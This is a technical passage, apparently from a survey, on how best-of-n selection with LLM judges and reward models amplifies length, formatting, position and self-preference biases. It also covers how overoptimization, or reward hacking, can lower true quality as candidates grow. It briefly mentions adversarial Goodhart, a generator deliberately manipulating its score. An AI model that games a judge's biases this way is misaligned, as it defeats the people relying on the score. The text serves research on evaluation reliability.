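For example, suppose a tenth of the generator's answers contain a table. The judge ranks nine in ten of these below every answer without a table, and the rest above every answer without one. Tables therefore lower the score on average. With 4 candidates, they appear in only 4% of winning answers, so a trial of that size would suggest that selection makes tables less common. But their share of the winners rises to 15% with 16 candidates and 47% with 64.

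### Bonuses that cancel

Selection depends on differences between scores, so an error that adds the same amount to every candidate's score does not affect the choice. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two answers to one prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to all the rewards does not change how well they fit such data, so training leaves the constant undetermined. Gao and colleagues shifted each of their reward models' scores to average zero without affecting best-of-n.

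A large part of a judge's scores can consist of constants shared by all answers to a prompt. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. Only the other 26%, which lay between answers to the same prompt, could affect which answer won.

If all candidates come from one model and a judge gives that model's answers a fixed bonus, the bonus cancels too. A self-preferring judge can then be harmless in best-of-n even though it would distort a comparison between models. This has some limits:

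- The bonus may vary between answers. If self-preference is really a preference for text the judge finds probable, the most predictable candidates get the largest bonus, and the bonus behaves like length in the model above.
- A scale with a maximum can turn a bonus into a tie. On a scale from 1 to 10, a bonus of 1.5 lifts answers that deserve 8.6 and 9.4 to the same 10.
- A verifier compares each answer with a standard instead of with the other candidates. If an answer needs a 7 to pass, a bonus of 1 lets through every answer that deserves between 6 and 7.

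A bias that averages near zero can still change rankings, because rankings depend on how much its effect varies from one answer to another. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues use this variation to explain why the rubric's layout changed so many of GPT-OSS-120B's top answers.

### Pools from more than one model

The bonus no longer cancels when the candidates come from different models. Suppose two models write equally good answers, with scores that follow the same bell curve, and the judge adds 0.5 standard deviations to the scores of one model. Numerical integration gives the favoured model's chance of supplying the winner:

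| Candidates from each model | Favoured model wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 64 | 79% |

The bonus is the same in each row, but the best scores vary less as the pool grows. The standard deviation is 1 for a single score, about 0.61 for the best of 8, and about 0.45 for the best of 64. A bonus of 0.5 is therefore harder to overcome in a large pool.

With one answer from each of eight models, as in the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, the same bonus would raise a model's chance of ranking first from 12.5% to about 24% if all eight were equally good. Removing the judge's own model from the pool may not eliminate the bias, because *Who Judges Matters* found a bonus for other models in the judge's family. Adjusting for blind human verdicts only moved the estimate of that bonus from 0.370 to 0.382, so better answers from those models probably don't explain it.

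The bonus affects the quality of the winner much less than it affects which answer wins. If the scores are otherwise accurate, the winner of a single pair has an expected quality of 0.53 with the bonus and 0.56 without it. The bonus changes the winner mainly when the two answers are close in quality, so choosing the worse one loses little. It is therefore a smaller problem for someone who only wants a good answer than for someone counting wins to compare models.

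### Position bias in tournaments

An answer's length is the same in every comparison, but its position can change, so Cai and colleagues treat display order as a property of the comparison. If the order is random each time, position bias helps and hurts every candidate equally often and therefore acts as noise.

*BayesJudge*, a study of paired news summaries by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, estimates GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second position. Under that estimate, a slightly better answer wins 37% of the time when it comes first and 85% when it comes second. In random order, it wins 61% of the time, compared with 65% for a judge without position bias. In a majority vote over 101 comparisons, each in a new random order, the better answer wins about 99% of the time. If it comes first in all 101, it loses more than 99% of the time.

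Even when the order is random, a strong bias can make the judge much less accurate. With the *BayesJudge* estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the same slightly better answer wins only 51% of single comparisons.

In a knockout, candidates meet in pairs and only the winner of each pair advances. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout's chance of failure has an upper limit of

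(1 − *p*)^*N* + *r* × e^(−2*K*(*c* − 0.5)²)

where *p* is the chance that a candidate is correct, *N* the number of candidates, *r* the number of rounds, *K* the number of comparisons per pair, and *c* the judge's chance of picking the correct answer over a wrong one. With *p* = 0.3, *c* = 0.7, 16 candidates and 100 comparisons per pair, the limit is about 0.5%. The catch is that *c* must exceed one half for every pair of a correct and a wrong answer. With a fixed order, a judge like GPT-4o-mini can fail this condition on close pairs, and then more comparisons only make the wrong result more certain.

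A fixed order can also decide a knockout tournament between equally good answers. Suppose the program always shows the earlier-listed candidate first, and the judge picks the first answer 68% of the time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports rates for prompted judges from 32% to 68% across datasets and generators, so this example uses the top of that range. With 8 candidates, the one at the top of the list must win three comparisons and is shown first in all of them, so it wins the tournament 31% of the time. The one at the bottom wins 3% of the time. With 64 candidates, the figures are 9.9% and 0.1%, so the ratio between them grows from about 10 to about 90.

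Replacing the knockout with a round-robin doesn't solve the problem if the answers in each pair still appear in a fixed order. Gondara and colleagues used prompted judges to compare every pair once, always showing the earlier-listed answer first. Among four candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the last one listed 44.6% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano selected the first 67.5% of the time, although list position was almost unrelated to quality.

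Guan and Du avoid a fixed order by asking for each comparison both ways round and choosing at random when the verdicts conflict. If the judge can't declare a tie and its two verdicts are independent, this is no more accurate than asking once in random order. The slightly better answer in the GPT-4o-mini example wins 61% of the time either way, at twice the cost. (Their judges could also express no preference, so the calculation doesn't fit their system exactly.)

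The bracket (who meets whom) can affect who wins even without position bias. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) constructs sets of majority preferences for 8, 16, 32 or more candidates under which any candidate can win, given a suitable bracket. Such sets need cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Guan and Du found few cycles, with 89–98% of triples free of them on each criterion. When they drew five random brackets per problem, accuracy on each dataset varied by at most about 4 percentage points. The bracket therefore had little effect on average accuracy, but it may still have changed which answer won on many individual problems.

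### Shared errors within a pool

Selection can amplify an error that the generator and judge share, depending on how many candidates contain it. Suppose both count 720 ways to seat six people at a round table, when the correct number is 120. If every candidate contains this mistake, it raises every score equally, so selection makes it neither more nor less common. But if only some candidates contain it, it raises their scores for a reason unrelated to quality, as length can, and selection favors them.

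Suppose 30% of the generator's answers are correct, 20% contain a mistake the judge shares, and 50% contain mistakes the judge recognises. The judge gives the same high score to correct answers and those with the shared mistake, and breaks ties at random.

| Candidates | Correct | Shared mistake | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 16 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

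Accuracy doubles but levels off at 60%, the maximum for any verifier that accepts the same answers. The frequency of the shared mistake also doubles, and with 16 candidates, a wrong answer that is selected almost certainly contains it. A judge that did not share this mistake would have reached 76% accuracy with 4 candidates and 99.7% with 16.

The table is for a judge that gives the shared mistake the same score as the correct answer. If the judge scored the mistake even slightly higher, accuracy would eventually fall as the pool grew.

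### How far selection moves the output

The usual measure of how strongly best-of-n selects is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator. For each selected answer, one divides its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the generator, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. The standard formula is

divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

By the earlier result, selection makes an answer *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as common. The logarithm of this ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. Among the winners, log *u* averages −1/*n*, so the divergence, which is the average of the logarithm, is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 0 for a single candidate, 0.64 for 4, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It grows slowly, by a little less than 1.4 for each fourfold increase in *n* once *n* is large.

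Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 at *n* = 64.

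The formula is nearly exact if every answer has a different score and the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues derive a bound by which the error at *n* = 64 is at most 0.008 when no answer has a probability above one in a million. Long texts usually meet this condition, but short answers often don't.

Ties also reduce the divergence. If a verifier accepts half of a generator's essays, the choice among the accepted ones is random, so the limit is again 0.69, as with two outputs. Random error has a similar effect. A judge that scored completely at random would return ordinary samples from the generator, with a divergence of zero for any *n*.

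Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve, selection can't raise the average score by more than √(2 × divergence) standard deviations. At *n* = 64, the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, not far above the 2.34 that perfect selection achieves. The same limit applies to how much selection can increase length or any other trait with similarly rare extremes, including unwanted traits.

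The divergence does not depend on what the judge rewards. With 64 candidates, it is 3.17 whether the judge ranks answers perfectly by quality or purely by length. Divergence is also a poor way to compare best-of-n with other methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against a reward model required far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to start damaging it.

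## Mathematical models of decline with more candidates

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, extra candidates always raise the winner's expected quality, though by less and less. Overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, can occur only if, among the highest-scoring answers, those with higher scores tend to be worse. The mathematical models below describe several ways this can happen, but most tests of them so far have used reward models rather than prompted judges.

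### When extreme length costs quality

Take the earlier score, Q + L + noise, where the three parts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose readers dislike answers of extreme length, so that

true quality = Q − 0.5L²

The judge's scores and choices stay the same. Among answers with score *s*, Q and L both average *s*/3, and L has a variance of 2/3 around that average. The expected true quality at score *s* is therefore

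*s*/3 − 0.5(*s*²/9 + 2/3) = *s*/3 − *s*²/18 − 1/3

Averaging this over the winning scores gives the following results, with each column rounded separately:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's Q | Cost of length | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 4.06 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 5.63 | 1.88 | 2.11 | −0.24 |

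The winner's average true quality peaks at about 18 candidates. Under the formula, an answer's true quality increases with its score up to a score of 3 and decreases after that. Only about 4% of the generator's answers score above 3, but the winner is one of these answers 16% of the time with 4 candidates and 93% of the time with 64. The decline is slow, and the winner is worse on average than a random answer only with more than 5,000 candidates.

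Checking the judge on ordinary answers could easily miss the problem, because the correlation between score and true quality over all answers is a respectable 0.47. Making the judge more consistent doesn't solve the problem. If repeated scoring averages out the noise, true quality peaks slightly higher, at 0.16, but at about 10 candidates instead of 18. With 64 candidates, it is −0.02 instead of 0.07, because the judge selects for length more reliably.

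### Regressional and extremal effects

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get good players on average, but not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers so unusual that the correlation no longer holds.

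The original length model has only the regressional effect. The winner's quality is a third of its score, and that quality keeps rising as candidates are added. Adding the penalty for extreme length produces the extremal effect, which causes quality to decline.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. Discounting gives a better estimate of how good the winner is, but if every score shrinks by the same fraction, the ranking stays the same and so does the choice. Knowing the extremal effect would change the choice. In the example, it is best to take the candidate whose score is closest to 3. But few answers have extreme scores, so there is little data from which to learn where the curve turns.

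The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal mechanism as a non-causal link between measure and goal, so changing one may not change the other. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better without the length making them better. They expected this effect to look much like the regressional one in their experiments. Best-of-n chooses among answers already written, so longer candidates may still be more informative. Instructing the generator to write more could make answers longer without making them more informative.

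Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### How many times the curve can turn

Researchers can study decline without assuming bell curves by plotting the average true quality of the generator's answers at each score percentile. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this quality curve determines the expected result of best-of-n for every *n*.

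Adding a candidate to *n* others changes the result only if it outscores the current leader. The chance that it moves the leading score from below percentile *u* (written as a fraction) to above it is *u*^*n*(1 − *u*), which is highest at *u* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from 64 candidates to 65 therefore changes the result mainly through answers near the 98.5th percentile. If quality declines at that step, the quality curve slopes downwards around that percentile.

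Gui and colleagues prove that the selected answer's true quality, plotted against the number of candidates, has no more turning points than true quality plotted against the judge's score. If true quality never falls as the score rises, more candidates never hurt. If true quality has a single peak as the score rises, the selected answer's quality has at most one peak as candidates are added.

In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues published a stronger theorem under the heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". They assume independent candidates, a different score for every answer, and a true quality that is bounded and never negative. The selection method must also shift probability smoothly towards higher scores as it gets stronger, which best-of-n does. They state that expected true quality then has at most one turning point, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and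 then rise.

Calling decline inevitable is misleading, because steady improvement is one of the four permitted shapes. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect score alone does not determine which shape occurs.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose the average true quality at percentile *u* is 4.1*u* − 7.5*u*² + 4*u*³, which stays between 0 and 0.7. Best-of-n then has an expected true quality of

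4.1*n*/(*n* + 1) − 7.5*n*/(*n* + 2) + 4*n*/(*n* + 3)

This is 0.550 for one candidate, 0.583 for 2, 0.554 for 8 and 0.585 for 64, so it rises, falls and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues' test, which looks at the slope of the quality curve at its two ends, would predict steady improvement. Their proof seems to fail because it applies a result about sign changes, which holds for a fixed function, to a function that changes with *n*. Gui and colleagues' theorem allows this example, because the quality curve itself turns twice.

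If the quality curve has a single peak, a developer can safely stop adding candidates when quality first declines, because adding more won't raise it above that peak. However, boundedness alone doesn't guarantee a single peak.

### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe best-of-n on questions with a right answer as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds only if the correct answer scores higher. If a share *p* of the generator's answers is correct, the contest is between the highest of about *np* scores and the highest of about *n*(1 − *p*).

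Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, what matters is which group has more scores at the very top. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the higher average decides the early trend and the wider spread decides the eventual one:

| Group with the higher average | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as *n* grows |
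|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards 0% |

The third row is overoptimization. To estimate when it sets in, Yano and colleagues use the approximation that the best of *n* scores lies √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average. Let μc and σc be the average and standard deviation for correct answers, and μw and σw those for wrong ones. Setting μc + σc√(2 log *n*) equal to μw + σw√(2 log *n*) gives the crossover

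*n*\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.4 for wrong answers, *n*\* is about 23. Yano and colleagues present *n*\* as a rough scale rather than the exact best number, and this example supports the caution. If half the generator's answers are correct, numerical integration gives:

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
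|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct winners | 50% | 66% | 67% | 66% | 59% | 49% |

Accuracy peaks at about 8 candidates and falls back to its starting level only with more than 200. The approximation is poor for small pools. It puts the best of 23 scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but the true figure is about 1.9. The formula also leaves out *p*. Yano and colleagues still report that *n*\* matched the observed peak well in their own simulations.

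They also scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models, using existing data from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers usually had a wider spread, as in the third row. For the reward model RAMO, on grade-school maths answers from Llama-3-8B, the published averages and variances give an *n*\* of about 22. For a Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers to the same questions, *n*\* is at least in the billions. The values differ this much because *n*\* depends exponentially on the squared ratio.

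A wide spread of scores isn't always harmful. RAMO's scores for the wrong maths answers were skewed towards low values, and best-of-n selection doesn't pick an answer with an unusually low score. In a formula based on standard deviations, that spread still raises the predicted risk of picking a wrong answer.

Average accuracy over all problems often kept rising. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it increased from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Nearly all of that fall came after 1,024 candidates, where accuracy was still 15.1%. A draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's highest-scoring answer 82% of the time, so the 3.7% figure depends more on that one answer to each problem than on the generator's answers in general.

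### Errors with heavy tails

An extreme score can come from a very good answer or a very large scoring error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer with size.

Suppose half the answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The score is the true quality plus an independent error. To reach a score of 10, a bad answer needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. The chance that an answer with a given score is good depends on the error distribution:

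| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's *t* error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace error a scale of 1, and the Student's *t* error 3 degrees of freedom. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9. Under the Laplace distribution, an error becomes about 2.7 times rarer with each additional point, whatever its size. Student's *t* has a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, and a score of 100 gives almost no information about quality.

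In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for answers that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of these answers returns to the generator's average. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

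Gui and colleagues obtain the corresponding results for best-of-n with bounded quality. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's quality approaches the best possible if the errors are normal, levels off above the average if they are Laplace-distributed, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. Independent heavy-tailed errors can therefore cancel the whole gain from selection, but in the limit they don't make the winner worse than a random answer.

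The decline may begin only when there are many candidates. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, quality declined within 512 candidates when the errors followed a *t* distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A rise throughout an experiment therefore doesn't rule out a decline with a larger pool.

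Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores were close to a bell curve. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed but doesn't prove it, since Kwa and colleagues could observe only the scores. They infer that the declines Gao and colleagues found probably arose because the errors depended on the quality of the answers.

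That kind of dependence can do damage even when every error follows a bell curve. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard bell curve, and the judge makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extreme scores then belong to middling answers, so the expected quality of the highest-scoring answers can't rise above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the score still favours the better answers within the middling group.)

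If scoring errors are largest for the worst answers, the selected answer can be worse than a random one. This is tail competition again, with graded quality instead of right and wrong answers. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of such errors, expected quality fell with more candidates in four of six settings, and in the worst case it fell below that of random choice. One of the scores that produced a decline had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a score can get most comparisons right and still lower quality if its errors are concentrated among the top-scored answers.

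### A judge that aims at the wrong answer

The best number of candidates can also be finite when the judge makes no random errors. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a generator that answers with a number and a judge that has its own target number, which may differ from the truth. The judge's score is minus the squared distance between the answer and that target.

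Suppose the truth is 1, the generator's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's target is 2. A single answer has an expected squared error of 2. If the judge picks the candidate closest to its target, the expected squared error is about 0.46 with 4 candidates, 0.45 with 8, 0.61 with 16 and 0.92 with 64. The error falls and then rises because selection moves the answer towards the truth and then past it. As the number of candidates grows without limit, the selected answer approaches 2 and the squared error approaches 1. If the judge's target were 3, the error would approach 4, twice that of a single unselected answer.

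Halder and Pehlevan's full model uses Bayesian linear regression with many input variables. It selects an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, and best-of-n is the limit where the highest-scoring answer is always chosen. Error falls steadily as the number of candidates grows if the judge's target is close enough to the truth, but if the target is too far off, error is lowest at a finite number of candidates. The best target for a given number of candidates is usually not the truth. In the one-number example, a judge whose target is too high can compensate for a generator whose answers are too low.

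In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B answered GSM8K questions, which are grade-school maths word problems. Either Mistral-7B, as a prompted judge, or a reward model trained to assess individual steps scored the answers. The best number of samples was finite, as the mathematical model predicts for a misaligned judge. In their slides, Halder and Pehlevan rightly describe the match as qualitative, because tail competition would produce the same shape. The test therefore doesn't show that a misplaced target was the cause.

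Their theory predicts that, with a nearly ideal score, error falls as a power of the number of candidates. The simplest case has an exponent of 2, so doubling the pool divides the error by four. The exponents they fitted to language-model data were only 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. With those exponents, doubling the pool removes about 12% and 4% of the error respectively. Adding candidates may therefore stop being worth the computation quite early, even where selection never becomes harmful.

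### Which assumptions fail for real judges

Assuming independent samples is reasonable when a program draws every candidate from the same prompt with the same settings, but not in scaffolded search, where the model often revises earlier candidates. If 64 candidates include many near-copies, they provide fewer than 64 separate chances of a very good answer or a very large scoring error, so both the gains and the losses may take more candidates to appear than the formulas predict. Iyengar notes that repeated verifier calls on the same candidate are also not independent, so a wrong answer that passes once is more likely than other wrong answers to pass again.

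The assumption of continuous scores fits prompted judges less well, because they give many answers the same score. Suppose a judge gives its top score to 5% of answers, of which 40% are correct. It gives the next score to 20%, of which 70% are correct, and a low score to the rest, of which 40% are correct. With ties broken at random, accuracy is 46% with one candidate, 57% with 8 and 41% with 64. It can't fall below 40%, because with many candidates the program is almost always choosing at random among top-scoring answers, 40% of which are correct. Bell-curve models that predict a fall towards zero therefore overstate the decline for such a judge, but accuracy can still decline when scores are coarse.

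*UniScale* (2026) reports clustered scores in 105,840 samples, with wrong answers' scores more spread out than those of correct ones. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.51. *UniScale* treats the spread as harmless uncertainty rather than a systematic tendency to overrate wrong answers. That may be right for a small pool, but tail competition could make the spread harmful in a large one, because random scatter may put a few wrong answers at the very top. The overall correlation doesn't show whether this happens.

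The formulas also assume that errors keep the same distribution, often a bell curve. Yano and colleagues tested the fit on competition maths problems. A bell curve fit RAMO's scores for correct answers acceptably on 47% of problems, and a more flexible skewed distribution did so on 81%.

Small changes to the input can also change the number of candidates at which accuracy peaks. Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems in different formats. When the input included the question, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When the input contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6.0 percentage points by 256. Replacing the question with a mask while keeping the conversational format produced no clear decline, so the missing question does not fully explain the drop.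 The change in format may have been partly responsible.

The error pattern also differs between tasks. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer. All six were on a set of Python programming problems. On those problems, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, selecting from any number of candidates gave lower accuracy than taking a single program without selection, and the drop at 32 candidates ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

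## Best-of-n experiments with a known answer

To find out how selection affects true quality, an experimenter needs a second measurement that is not used in the selection. For maths and programming, this can be an exact check, but for open-ended writing it is usually a stored rating or another model's verdict, which makes the result less certain.

People often confuse three outcomes of these experiments. In a weak gain, the chosen answer is better than a random one but much worse than the best available. In a plateau, adding candidates stops improving the chosen answer. In a decline, adding candidates makes the chosen answer worse, and only this outcome is overoptimization. A single pool size is enough to detect a weak gain, but detecting a plateau or a decline requires testing several.

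### A reward model in place of human readers

The best-known evidence of decline comes from 2022. Human ratings of thousands of answers per prompt would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for the human readers:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defines true quality.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scores higher as the better one.
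3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels.
4. A small model picks the best of *n* answers, and the gold model scores the winner.

As *n* increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A short formula fitted the gold scores well:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The score is in standard deviations above the generator's average. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the number of candidates at that peak is extremely sensitive to β. With α = 1 and two illustrative values of β, the formula gives:

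| Candidates | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling β moves the peak from about 1,400 candidates to about 12. With the smaller β, an experiment that stopped at 64 candidates would show only improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. This is better evidence than fitting a curve to results they had already seen. The formula describes the decline but doesn't explain it, and several mechanisms in the mathematical models could produce a similar curve.

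Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as much data helped substantially.

A stronger generator did not change the pattern much. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the answers started out better and selection improved them less. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same.

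The design's main weakness is that it treats whatever the gold model scores highly as good. If the gold model overrates long answers and a small model learns to do the same, the experiment does not count this as an error. The gold model's labels also contain none of the disagreement found among human annotators. The decline in quality as judged by real readers could therefore be larger than the measured decline.

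All the scorers in this experiment were reward models. The nearest equivalent for prompted judges is Halder and Pehlevan's test with Mistral-7B on school maths, where the best number of samples was also finite.

### Formatting and length in larger pools

Tracking a visible trait among the winners is easier than measuring their quality. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tracked bold text and lists. They trained a reward model on ordinary comparisons plus biased ones equal to 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. In test pairs that differed only in formatting, the model scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time.

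This model then selected among answers from Llama-3-8B. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Selection amplified both traits, but by much less than it could have. If each candidate independently had a 42.8% chance of containing bold text, a program that chose a bold answer whenever one was available would return one 89% of the time with four candidates. Real candidates for the same prompt are more alike, which lowers this figure, but the reward model was clearly responding to much more than formatting.

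Some of the increase may not come from bias. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model after removing every example with bold text or lists from the training data. It preferred the list version in 51% of the test pairs, which is nearly neutral, yet lists still became more common among the answers it selected as the pool grew. Perhaps the better answers contained more lists. The experiment had no separate measure of quality, so it can't show whether the answers got worse as formatting increased.

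The results for length are less clear-cut. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. A GPT-4 judge then compared the answers each model selected with answers by GPT-4.

| Reward model | Candidates | Average length of winner, in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
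| Ordinary | 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Robust | 8 | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Robust | 64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

The ordinary model chose much longer answers than the robust one, but its winners did not get longer between 8 and 64 candidates. The bell-curve model of length bias predicts that their excess length should have grown by about 65%. Most of the lengthening may have happened within the first 8 candidates, or the model may have stopped rewarding length beyond a certain point. The average length of an unselected answer would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it. (The robust model's identical averages are a surprising coincidence and could be a copying error.)

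Win rates rose for both reward models. Despite its clear length bias, the ordinary model benefited from more candidates, at least up to 64 and as judged by GPT-4.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues used a trait designed to be unrelated to quality. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the reward models' training data, then put the same words before a random 5% to 50% of the candidates. The opening affected the robust model's winners less than the ordinary model's. Such a bias can do more damage in a larger pool. If 5% of candidates have the opening, a model that always rewards it can select an answer with the opening 34% of the time from 8 candidates and 96% of the time from 64.

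### The share of the possible gain

With prompted judges, the most detailed results concern weak gains. Landesberg measures the share of the possible gain, which the paper calls recovery:

share = (quality of the selected answer − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

A random choice scores 0% on average and a perfect one scores 100%. When one candidate is much better than the rest, even the second-best can score below 0%. In the earlier example with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, picking the second-best answer gives a share of −27% because its quality is below the average of the four.

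In the test where GPT-5 achieved 21.0%, three of the four answers to each prompt came from versions of Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. A judge that ruled out one of the three inferior answers and chose at random among the rest would do about as well.

GPT-5's correlation with the labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts, and adding an easy case makes the overall figure even more misleading. When Landesberg included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

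Five other judges scored the answers to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is always lower than the overall correlation. Ranking these five judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by share of the possible gain, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. A developer could have used either correlation to choose the best of the five, but the overall correlation is a poor guide to how much selection will help.

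The reference labels are the weak point of these results. Landesberg takes them from an existing dataset without explaining how they were produced. GPT-5.2 may be a much better judge than GPT-5, but it would also score well if a similar model had written the labels.

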